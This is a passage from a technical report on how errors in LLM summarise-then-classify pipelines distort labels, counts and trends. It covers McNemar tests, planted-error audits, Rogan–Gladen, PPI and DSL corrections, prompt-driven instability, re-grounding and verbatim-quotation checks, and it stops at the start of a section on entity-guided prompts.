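The classifier is right on 84% of the full texts and 78.5% of the summaries. Of the pipeline's 43 errors, 25 also occur with the full text, so a better summary alone might not fix them. The other 18 occur only with the summary. In seven cases the classifier is right with the summary but wrong with the full text.

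McNemar's test estimates whether a difference like this could be due to chance. It ignores the 175 reports where both versions were right or both were wrong, and uses only the 25 where one was right and the other wrong:

χ² = (18 − 7)² / (18 + 7) = 4.84

This gives a p-value of 0.028. If summarising made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of samples. The net loss is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 10.3. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 168 with 157 correct labels would give a p-value of 0.16 and not detect the difference.

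The exact version of the test treats the 25 reports as coin tosses and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7, which is 4.3%. The mid-p version gives half weight to the observed split, which lowers the result to 2.9%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in thousands of scenarios in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, and recommend mid-p because the exact version misses too many real differences. The formula above is also acceptable if a slightly higher rate of false alarms doesn't matter. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, also notes that mid-p is often preferred for small to moderate samples.

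With only ten incidents, the test is almost useless. Summarising would have to make five correct labels wrong, and no wrong labels right, before the mid-p value fell below 0.05. A large effect is easier to detect, as in the study of Japanese medical videos, where the classifier was right on 67 of 74 full transcripts and 40 of 74 summaries. The paired results are unpublished, but the classifier got only seven full transcripts wrong, so summarising can have corrected at most seven labels and introduced at most 34 errors. Those maximums give the smallest possible χ², 27² / 41 = 17.8, which is still far beyond what chance would explain.

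Noise from rereading tends to add equally to the 18 and the 7, so it doesn't create a false difference, but it can hide a real one. Ten extra reports in each cell would make the split 28 to 17 and raise the p-value to 0.10.

The test would also miss a shift like the one in the relevance ratings, where the mix of labels changed but agreement with people hardly did. The researchers can check for such a shift by running the test again on the labels themselves, for example by counting the reports labelled "fatal" from the full text but "non-fatal" from the summary, and those labelled the other way round.

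Finally, someone has to read the 18 reports that the classifier got wrong only when it used the summary. The error is the summariser's if the summary omits or alters the deciding fact, and the classifier's if the summary states that fact correctly.

### Planting errors

Researchers can also change a text deliberately and see whether the label changes as it should. They know exactly what they changed, so they don't need to wait for an error to occur naturally. For the Port Ellery report, four edits would test different parts of the pipeline:

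| Edit | Correct score for physical harm | Likely problem if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the death from the summary | 2 | The classifier counts injured people as casualties |
| Delete the death from the report | 2 | The summariser invents a death, or the classifier misreads the scale |
| Move the death to the start of the report | 3 | The summariser or classifier misses the death even in a prominent position |
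| Change the man's age from 71 to 61 in the report | 3 | An irrelevant detail affects the label, or the labels are unstable |

The classifier would still give a 3 after the first edit removed the death, which would expose the misreading of "casualties". Comparing the classifier's label with the reference label can't reveal that error.

The unedited texts need to go through the pipeline too, because an error in an edited text may have been there before the edit. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers on one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. The clean copies showed how often the reviewers raised false alarms. The planted errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and each edited copy had at most four, so that it would resemble a real paper.

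The choice of errors also matters. In *FLAWS* (2025), another test on scientific papers, an LLM identified each paper's key claims and then wrote errors that would undermine them, rather than using a fixed list of error types. The equivalent in a labelling pipeline is to edit the evidence relevant to the label, since a random edit would usually leave the correct label unchanged.

If an LLM is used to plant errors in summaries, a person should check a sample of its edits. Vasava and Jiang inspected 20 pairs of original and altered summaries for each type of error, and usually 19 or 20 were correct. In most of the failures, GPT-4o had returned the summary unchanged. A pipeline that gave both identical summaries the same label would then wrongly appear to have missed an error.

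Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. Venkat and Anjali tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as unreliable. They planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. The system withheld every answer with an invented table, a faulty link between tables, a placeholder code used as a real value or a wrong number. It withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with the other four kinds, such as a wrong time period or a partial answer. But it had withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the errors were planted. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own.

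## How label errors distort counts and trends

Wrong labels can still produce a correct total. In the invented confusion matrix near the start, eight missed deaths and eight false alarms happened to cancel out, so the count of fatal events was right. The error in a count depends on the rate of missed cases, the rate of false alarms, and how common the category is.

### Two error rates and the observed share

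Sensitivity is the share of texts in a category that the pipeline puts there. Specificity is the share of texts outside the category that it keeps out. If p is the true share of texts in the category, the pipeline reports:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the correct labels and the second part counts the false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports describe a death, and a team then switches to a summariser that more often writes "casualties" for people who were only hurt:

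| | Old summariser | New summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Fatal reports labelled fatal | 80 | 80 |
| Other reports labelled fatal | 45 | 72 |
| Observed share | 12.5% | 15.2% |

A chart of these labels would show fatal events rising by about a fifth, even though the actual number had not changed. A three-percentage-point drop in specificity is enough to cause this because there are nine times as many non-fatal reports as fatal ones.

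Constant error rates distort trends too, by shrinking them. The observed share changes by the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a factor called Youden's J. For the old summariser, J is 0.75. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the observed share would rise from 12.5% to 20%, an increase of only 60%.

False alarms distort counts of rare categories most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of a platform where 0.1% of content breaks the rules. An LLM that finds 90% of that content and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would overstate the share of rule-breaking content by about 90%.

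### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula round:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10% for the old summariser and (0.152 − 0.08) / 0.72 = 10% for the new one, so the false rise disappears.

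The apparent rise disappears only if someone has measured the new summariser's error rates. A team that kept using the old rates would calculate (0.152 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 13.6%. The correction would then increase the apparent rise from about a fifth to more than a third.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that searched 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs of four kinds of vulnerability, including mental ill health and substance misuse. Adjusting for the model's errors lowered all four estimates, mainly because many of its uncertain flags were false alarms.

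### When the correction fails

The error rates are estimated from a validation sample, so the corrected count is uncertain too. If the sample has 200 random reports and 10% of them describe a death, sensitivity is estimated from about 20 reports, and an estimate of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The corrected share of 10% has a margin of about 4.5 points, even if the pipeline has labelled millions of reports.

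A low J makes this worse because the formula divides by J. At J = 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. The corrected share can also be negative. If the observed share is 3% and the estimated specificity is 0.95, the formula gives about −2.7%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studied pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, where about one report in a thousand was a true case. At that rate, a specificity even slightly below perfect would have produced more false positives than true cases. The study therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports selected by an initial screen, 78% of which were true cases. It separately estimated how many cases the screen had missed and added them to the corrected count.

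Error rates that differ between groups are more dangerous, because the corrected result can be wrong and still look precise. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an LLM judge, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

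| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | |
| No correction | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |

Gemma was slightly more accurate, but the uncorrected labels made it look much less accurate, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled this mistake. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The same problems could affect a comparison between two newspapers or two years.

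Separate correction does better when the classifier is reasonably good. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two test conditions separately reduced the measured difference between them from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The difference was 7.0 points based on labels from the study's main rater, another LLM. If each condition's share in those labels could be off by five points, the true difference could be anywhere from −3 to +17 points.

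### Why errors differ between groups

Several of the errors described in earlier sections would affect some groups of texts more than others. Truncation removes facts only from articles above the length limit. One browser softened right-leaning articles more than left-leaning ones, and a model may find facts less reliably in Arabic than in English. Errors would also vary with the date of the event, because a summariser can fill gaps from memory only for older events, and recent incidents may have little coverage.

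Longer logs can also produce more false alarms. In the police study, the model read each log in segments, and each log received the highest rating given to any of its segments. If errors were independent, even a 3% chance of a false alarm per segment would become a 26% chance of at least one over ten segments. Longer logs would therefore appear to involve vulnerable people more often.

Suppose two news outlets each report deaths in 10% of their articles. The pipeline has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the outlet with short articles and 0.60 for the one with long articles. The observed shares would be 13.5% and 10.5%, and classification errors would account for the entire difference. If the outlet with long articles then grew from half of the collection to four-fifths, the overall observed share would fall from 12.0% to 11.1%, even with each outlet's error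 rates unchanged.

A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other factors, has the same weakness. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records, some from patients who had taken a new drug, and three annotators who marked which records mentioned a bad reaction. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the scale the regression uses.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
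|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the least biased result, though its random errors still made the drug's effect look smaller, just as constant error rates make a trend look smaller. The other two annotators had almost equal accuracy but opposite biases, so a researcher could not have predicted the direction of the bias from an accuracy score.

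When labelling errors are correlated with the factors in a regression, labelling more records does not make the estimate converge on the truth, however small the average error (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) found that communication researchers largely ignored this problem, although human-labelled validation data can correct the bias.

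### Correcting estimates with a random human-labelled sample

Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, researchers can measure directly how far the machine's total is off in a random sample and subtract that difference from the total for the whole collection. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a share, it can be written as:

corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (machine share overall − machine share in sample)

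In basic PPI, λ is 1. Suppose the pipeline labels 12.5% of all reports as fatal. In a random sample of 200, it labels 26 as fatal (13.0%) and the reviewers label 21 (10.5%). The corrected share is 10.5% + (12.5% − 13.0%) = 10.0%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ, the weight given to the machine labels, to minimize the margin of error. It gives poor labels less weight, and at λ = 0 it ignores them. When the error rates come from the same random sample, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J, so it gives more weight to the machine labels as they get worse.

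Variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) allow a comparison for the old summariser, with 200 human labels and a very large collection:

| Method | λ | Margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | 1 | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | ±4.5 points |

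Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is as precise as about 370 human labels alone would be, so adding the pipeline's labels improves precision as much as adding roughly 170 human labels.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to regressions. A model first predicts the human label for every text from the machine label and other known features, such as length or outlet. DSL then replaces each label with:

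corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. Suppose people label one report in ten (π = 0.1) and the prediction for one of those reports is 0.6. If the human label is 1, the corrected label is 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6. This value is meaningless for a single report, but each labelled report represents ten, so the corrections remove the predictions' bias on average. The researcher can then run the regression on the corrected labels.

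Both methods work whatever pattern the machine's errors follow, but they require a random sample of texts with correct human labels. DSL lets researchers sample some kinds of text more heavily, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Checking only the reports with low confidence scores would break that rule. Comparing years also requires enough human labels from each year. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL and tested it on 18 tasks, notes that the method assumes the whole collection is available from the start. An incident database that grows every week would need fresh samples.

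### How well the corrections perform

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Two LLM judges predicted which answer people had preferred, and a random 10% of the human choices served as the validation sample. In some cases, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen intervals.

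The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human choices in each sample would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide without any machine labels, so PPI++ prevented harm here, but the judges added no precision. PPI++ can also fail. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 0.149 instead of 0.048, and its interval did not contain the true value.

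*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI in regressions on four datasets. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. With more, they usually came closer than the expert sample alone to the result obtained when experts labeled the whole dataset. DSL did better than PPI on average. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL was worse than using only the expert labels at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why.

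Human labels contain errors too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, adapted DSL for projects in which two reviewers label a sample and an expert settles some of the cases. In their tests, using the reviewers' labels as well as the expert's reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's alone. The expert must also check a random share of the cases on which the reviewers agreed, because both reviewers may have made the same mistake.

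Some texts may have no single correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs. The recent models agreed with the three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on texts that also divided the coders. Clearer instructions raised agreement. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose reporting a range that reflects the ambiguous texts instead of treating every disagreement as a model error. However, their coders and models read the same texts. A pipeline that uses summaries can mislabel an unambiguous report of a fatal crash because the summary left out the death.

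### How model and prompt choices change conclusions

Researchers have to choose a model and write a prompt before they have any labels, and different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral labelled texts by their stance on abortion. It labelled 37.1% of them as against when the prompt stressed safety, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the reference labels, 67.5% were against.

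Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices produce a wrong conclusion. They called this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. They counted an LLM result as wrong if it showed a difference that was absent from the human-label result, missed one that was present, or reversed its direction.

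| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. By this measure, the smallest models did barely better than random labelling. Good labelling scores did not guarantee correct conclusions, since one task had an F1 score of 93% but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

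Someone looking for a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, there were at least 90 combinations to try, but even among the seven best models the figure was 69.7%.

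These rates partly reflect a strict definition of error. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the LLM labels give 0.051, the LLM's conclusion counts as wrong, though the evidence is almost the same. The risk of a false difference was highest, at close to 70%, when the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05, but it remained substantial well away from that threshold. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

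Newer studies have found similar instability. Yang and Wang had eight LLMs rescore essays from a trial of a reading programme in 30 US schools. The estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with LLM scores, and the model whose scores correlated best with human scores did not give the largest effect. In a second study, of Russian state television, results from some models reproduced the original finding that the news credits officials for good economic news, while results from others suggested that it blames them for bad news.

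No general rule for choosing a model seems to solve this. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks. The best model varied with the task, larger models were not reliably better, and popular prompting techniques sometimes made results worse. They recommend checking candidate set-ups against human labels, testing any revised prompt on a separate set of human-labelled texts, and settling on one set-up before labelling the full collection.

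Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. With 100 human labels and no LLM labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and LLM labels without a correction. The DSL correction also reduced false differences, but its rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture's. A project looking for early signs of a new kind of harm might reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid missing real differences.

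### Classifiers trained on LLM labels

To save money, a team may have an LLM label a few thousand texts and use them to train a small classifier for the rest. The classifier learns the LLM's mistakes along with its correct labels. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained the small model RoBERTa on human labels and on labels from two sizes of the LLM Qwen2.5. The table shows average accuracy, with macro F1 in brackets.

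| Task | Human labels | Qwen2.5 3B labels | Qwen2.5 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 (93.8) | 93.3 (93.3) | 93.0 (92.9) |
| Product categories | 96.3 (96.2) | 66.1 (66.6) | 92.7 (92.9) |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 (79.4) | 66.0 (41.9) | 71.5 (60.6) |
| Hate speech | 91.1 (75.2) | 86.9 (65.2) | 83.9 (56.5) |

LLM labels did almost no harm on film reviews, which were split evenly between positive and negative. On manifestos and hate speech, F1 fell much further than accuracy because the classifiers did badly on the less common categories. Counts of rare categories would therefore be especially unreliable.

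Classifiers trained on LLM labels were also less stable. When Lu and Smith trained the manifesto classifier five times on human labels, 82% of its predictions were the same every time, compared with 30% when they used labels from the 7B model. Adding more LLM-labelled texts soon stopped helping because each new batch repeated the same systematic errors.

One remedy was to have the LLM label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and to use human labels wherever its answers differed. This raised accuracy on manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, but the repeated labelling reduced the saving. The LLMs in the study were small, and better ones would probably make fewer mistakes. This remedy would still miss mistakes that an LLM makes consistently, such as giving the same wrong label whenever a summary omits a death.

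### The AI Incident Tracker's published trends

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, in the AI Incident Tracker's labels for 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, as did the share caused intentionally. The share attributed to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. The Initiative calls these trends "indicative" and says they need further analysis, partly because some reports are much more detailed than others.

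There are good reasons to think the trends could be real. The June 2025 update reclassified all earlier incidents, so a change of model between years is less likely to have created a trend. If the error rates are the same in every year, the labels show the correct direction of change but understate its size. Label errors alone could produce a steady rise in recorded fraud only if the error rates drifted in the same direction year after year.

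Sensitivity may have drifted because the reports themselves changed. If later articles about scams state the criminal's intention more clearly, sensitivity for both fraud and intent would rise. The trends in fraud and intent are also not independent evidence, since fraud is intentional by definition and one misread report can affect both labels. Because shares add up to 100%, a surge in reported scams could explain the falling share of capability failures, even if their number stayed the same and every label were correct.

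To test this, people could read the original reports for a random sample of each year's incidents and label them. With error rates like the old summariser's, PPI++ and 100 human labels a year could measure a rise from 10% to 20% between two years with a margin of error of at most about seven points. That would be enough to confirm a doubling, but not a rise from 10% to 13%.

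## Pipeline designs that reduce the errors

The surest way to prevent a summary from changing a label is to remove the summary. If the pipeline needs one, the builder can also give the classifier the original text, check the summary before classification, change what the summary contains, or withhold labels that lack evidence.

### Classifying the full text directly

If one LLM call assigns every label, ordinary news articles are usually short and cheap enough to classify without a summary. Sebők and colleagues concluded that existing trained classifiers can handle long documents without special designs such as Longformer, and that training on a mix of short and long texts works better than training on either alone. Generative LLMs have larger context windows but labelled policy topics less accurately than the trained classifiers. A team with thousands of labelled examples may therefore not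 need summaries or an LLM.

*Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes a system of LLM agents for legal work, reports that GPT-5.4 mini passed fewer tasks as the source documents grew longer, and that giving it a stored summary of each document hardly changed that decline. The worst losses came in tasks such as extracting and comparing facts, where the model worked from the summary instead of using it to find the relevant passage in the original.

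A summary can still save money if a team expects to label the same collection many times. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) gives an idea of the savings from shorter input. Models wrote plain-language summaries of medical papers 5.31 times faster from the abstracts than from the full papers, and the summaries scored at least as well. This result may not carry over to classification from LLM summaries, because scientists write abstracts to contain their main findings and the task involved no labels.

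The other good reason is distracting text, especially for a small classifier. Deleting the distracting passages may be safer than paraphrasing everything because it keeps the original wording of the rest, which seems to have helped in the study of Japanese medical videos.

### Re-grounding and the decomposition tax

Re-grounding means giving a later step of a pipeline the original source text again. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy this recovers. It tested 21 open-weight models, none larger than 24 billion parameters, on mathematics problems solved in several steps. In one version, each step after the first received only the previous step's output, and in the other it also received the original problem. The prompts and the number of steps were the same in both versions, and the "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy between them.

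Gemma-3-12B paid the largest tax in the main tests, on 200 problems from a benchmark called MATH-500:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Four steps, original problem hidden from later steps | 15.0% |
| Four steps, original problem visible to every step | 55.5% |
| One call | 79.5% |

Re-grounding recovered about 63% of the gap between the first pipeline and the single call, which was typical across the experiments. With this four-step design, however, the re-grounded version beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Newer models were also affected, and Gemma-4-12B lost 37.0 points when its later steps couldn't see the problem.

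Longer prompts alone did not explain the gain. On GSM-Hard, a second set of mathematics problems, Bu and colleagues replaced all the words in each problem, or all but one, with blanks, and three models did no better than without re-grounding. Showing half the problem recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three-quarters recovered only 15–40%.

The tax averaged 15.2 points for steps that condensed the problem and 3.9 for steps that preserved more of it. The condensing steps also wrote lists while the preserving ones wrote prose, so a further experiment varied content and format separately. The table gives the tax for Gemma-3-12B, in percentage points.

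| What the first step had to keep | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus the relationships between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |

A list of facts can lose the relationships between them. If Tom has three times as many apples as Ann and together they have 24, a list containing only "3" and "24" isn't enough to work out how many each has. When models produced lists, asking them to include the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the Port Ellery report, the words "one of the four" express a similar relationship. Without them, a record with "injured: 4" and "dead: 1" doesn't show whether the crash had four victims or five.

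If only one step can receive the original input again (re-grounding), it should be the step after the one that loses information. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline with a single condensing step in the middle. For all seven models, on both sets of problems, re-grounding the step after it worked better than re-grounding the step before it. For Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every step raised accuracy by 25.0 points, re-grounding only the later step raised it by 23.5, and re-grounding only the earlier step lowered it by 2.5. A stronger rule for predicting from the prompts which step would be hurt most failed when tested, so builders have to find that step by trying each one.

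All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where one missing relationship can make a problem unsolvable. On LastLetter, a non-mathematical task, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. Applying the results to news labels is therefore an inference. A topic label would probably lose much less than a mathematics answer, but a severity label that depends on one sentence may behave more like the mathematics. The financial labels in the study by Lee and colleagues give some direct support for this, since restoring lost context reversed some of the flips.

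In a two-step pipeline, summarization loses information before the classifier runs, so re-grounding means giving the classifier the whole article along with the summary. If the summary is 28% as long as the article, the two calls process about 2.56 times the article's length, while direct classification processes the article once. Re-grounding therefore only makes sense if the summary has another use or if the pipeline re-grounds just the doubtful cases.

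### Checks at each handoff

A pipeline can instead correct the intermediate text before the next step uses it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this in a pipeline that wrote financial reports. The first model extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it for internal consistency without seeing the filings.

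In one experiment, researchers planted 346 errors in the output of the first model in a pipeline, across 140 questions. The errors changed money amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. A program then compared figures with reference values, either once at the end or at every handoff between models.

| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports with no surviving error | Consistency score (1–5) |
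|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

The final check could flag an error but not correct it, because no later model received the result, so it was almost bound to leave as many errors as no check at all. The handoff checks passed corrections on, so the 42-point difference reflects the ability to correct errors as well as the timing of the checks. A final check that could send a report back for revision might do much better.

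The checker also had reference figures. A news pipeline has none for the number of people hurt in an event, but it can compare the summary's numbers with those in the source text. The first check came immediately after the point where Singh and Pawar planted the errors, which helps explain why it caught 75.4% of them and all three checks together caught only 76.9%. The first check could not have caught errors that a later model introduced.

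Another of their experiments gives better evidence for checking early. When GPT-4o looked for the planted errors without reference figures, its detection rate fell from 72.0% after the first step to 50.9% after the last. By then, a wrong cost figure might appear only as a percentage increase or a sentence about financial difficulties.

In 87 of the 266 errors that the handoff checks caught, the wrong figure was removed but the next model did not insert the right one. This probably contributed to the lower consistency score, though the judge that gave the scores had no reference figures and so could not reward accuracy. In a labelling pipeline, a missing figure could be as harmful as the original error. If a check deletes a wrong death toll and nothing replaces it, the classifier may label the event as having no deaths.

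A summarise-then-classify pipeline usually has just one handoff, so the faithfulness and omission checks described earlier should run before the classifier assigns a label. When a check fails, the pipeline should attach the correct passage.

### Summaries written for the labelling question

A general summary can emphasise facts that are irrelevant to the label. In *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of companies, and a classifier used them to assign each company to an industry. The description of Sparton Corporation emphasised sidelines such as medical instruments, so the classifier put the company under measuring and medical equipment instead of electronics. An instruction to describe the company's main business might have prevented this.

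In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023) built a system that searched the web for evidence about a politician's claim and used a GPT-3.5 model to summarise each document with respect to that claim. A small classifier then rated the claim on a six-level scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Some prompts included four examples of good summaries, partly to show the model how to say that a document was irrelevant.

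| Evidence given to the classifier | Exact label right | Within one level | Summaries rated fully faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 25.5% | 68.0% | |
| Passages from the documents | 29.0% | 66.0% | |
| Summaries, no examples in the prompt | 33.0% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, four examples in the prompt | 35.0% | 76.5% | 82.5% |

The test had only 200 claims, and the four-point gap in exact accuracy between the passages and the first kind of summary could be due to chance. The gap in accuracy to within one level was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passages exceeded the classifier's length limit and that the classifier could not easily find the relevant parts. Today's LLMs have much less trouble with both. Chen and colleagues did not compare these summaries with general ones, so the results don't show how much the focus on the claim contributed.

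Focused summaries can still lack the deciding fact. Using the summaries written with examples, people could not answer 36.0% of the questions relevant to the claims, mostly because the search had not found the information. The figure was lower for the less faithful summaries (29.8%), probably because some of their answers were invented.

Telling the summariser what the label is for can also lead it to include a verdict, which the classifier may then copy. When the researchers asked for one summary of all the documents, the model often added a verdict, such as a statement that the evidence refuted the claim. For severity, it is safer to ask how badly people were hurt and whether anyone died than to ask for "evidence that the event was serious". Focused summaries also reduce the saving from reuse, because a summary written for severity may omit information needed for a slant label.

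### Fields with verbatim quotations

A pipeline can replace the prose summary with a record that pairs every value with a quotation from the source. A program then searches the source for each quotation. This check takes almost no compute, doesn't need a second model, and always gives the same result on the same input.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used the method on descriptions of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. An LLM filled in fields such as toxicity and minimum temperature, with a quotation for each value. The outcomes for 10.8 million possible entries were:

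| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 52.99% |
| Left blank by the model | 37.47% |
| Rejected because the quotation was not in the source | 9.46% |
| Rejected because the field or value was not allowed | 0.09% |

The string check rejected about a hundred times as many entries as the list of allowed values did. A model can easily choose a permitted value such as "toxic" without evidence for it. But the string check needs monitoring. A later audit found only 90.12% of the stored quotations word for word in the source texts, although every stored entry should have passed the same test.

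A matching quotation also doesn't prove that the value is right. Wang found that every quotation supported its value in a sample of 100 entries, but the sample excluded the most safety-critical fields. Another LLM had written the species descriptions, so a quotation from a mistaken description would still pass.

Support is much weaker when a claim contains several details. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 LLMs answer 222 questions from medical guidelines, with a quotation after each claim. The program allowed small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. An LLM judge, which agreed closely with two human reviewers, decided whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

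| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most failed claims included details that their quotations didn't support. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation supported the aspirin and not the date. The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the text the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched for it, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Low support was therefore often due to quotations that were too short, and telling models to quote evidence for every point improved most of their scores.

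Longer claims had less support, which suggests limiting each field to one fact. One quotation is enough to support "Deaths: 1", but "a man died after a software fault" also needs a quotation for the cause.

Matching rules can be too strict or too loose. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a program checked quotations against climate papers and accepted any that were at least 80% similar to the source. It failed to match 7.74% of them, but only 1.44% after the researchers excluded text about tables and figures. Many of the failures were probably false alarms caused by converting PDF pages to plain text. But an 80% threshold is too loose for short details such as numbers and words like "not", which need an exact match. If a model changed the victim's age in "a man of 71, died of his injuries on Thursday night" to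 61, only one of 51 characters would differ, and the false quotation would still pass at 98% similarity.

### Entity-guided prompts

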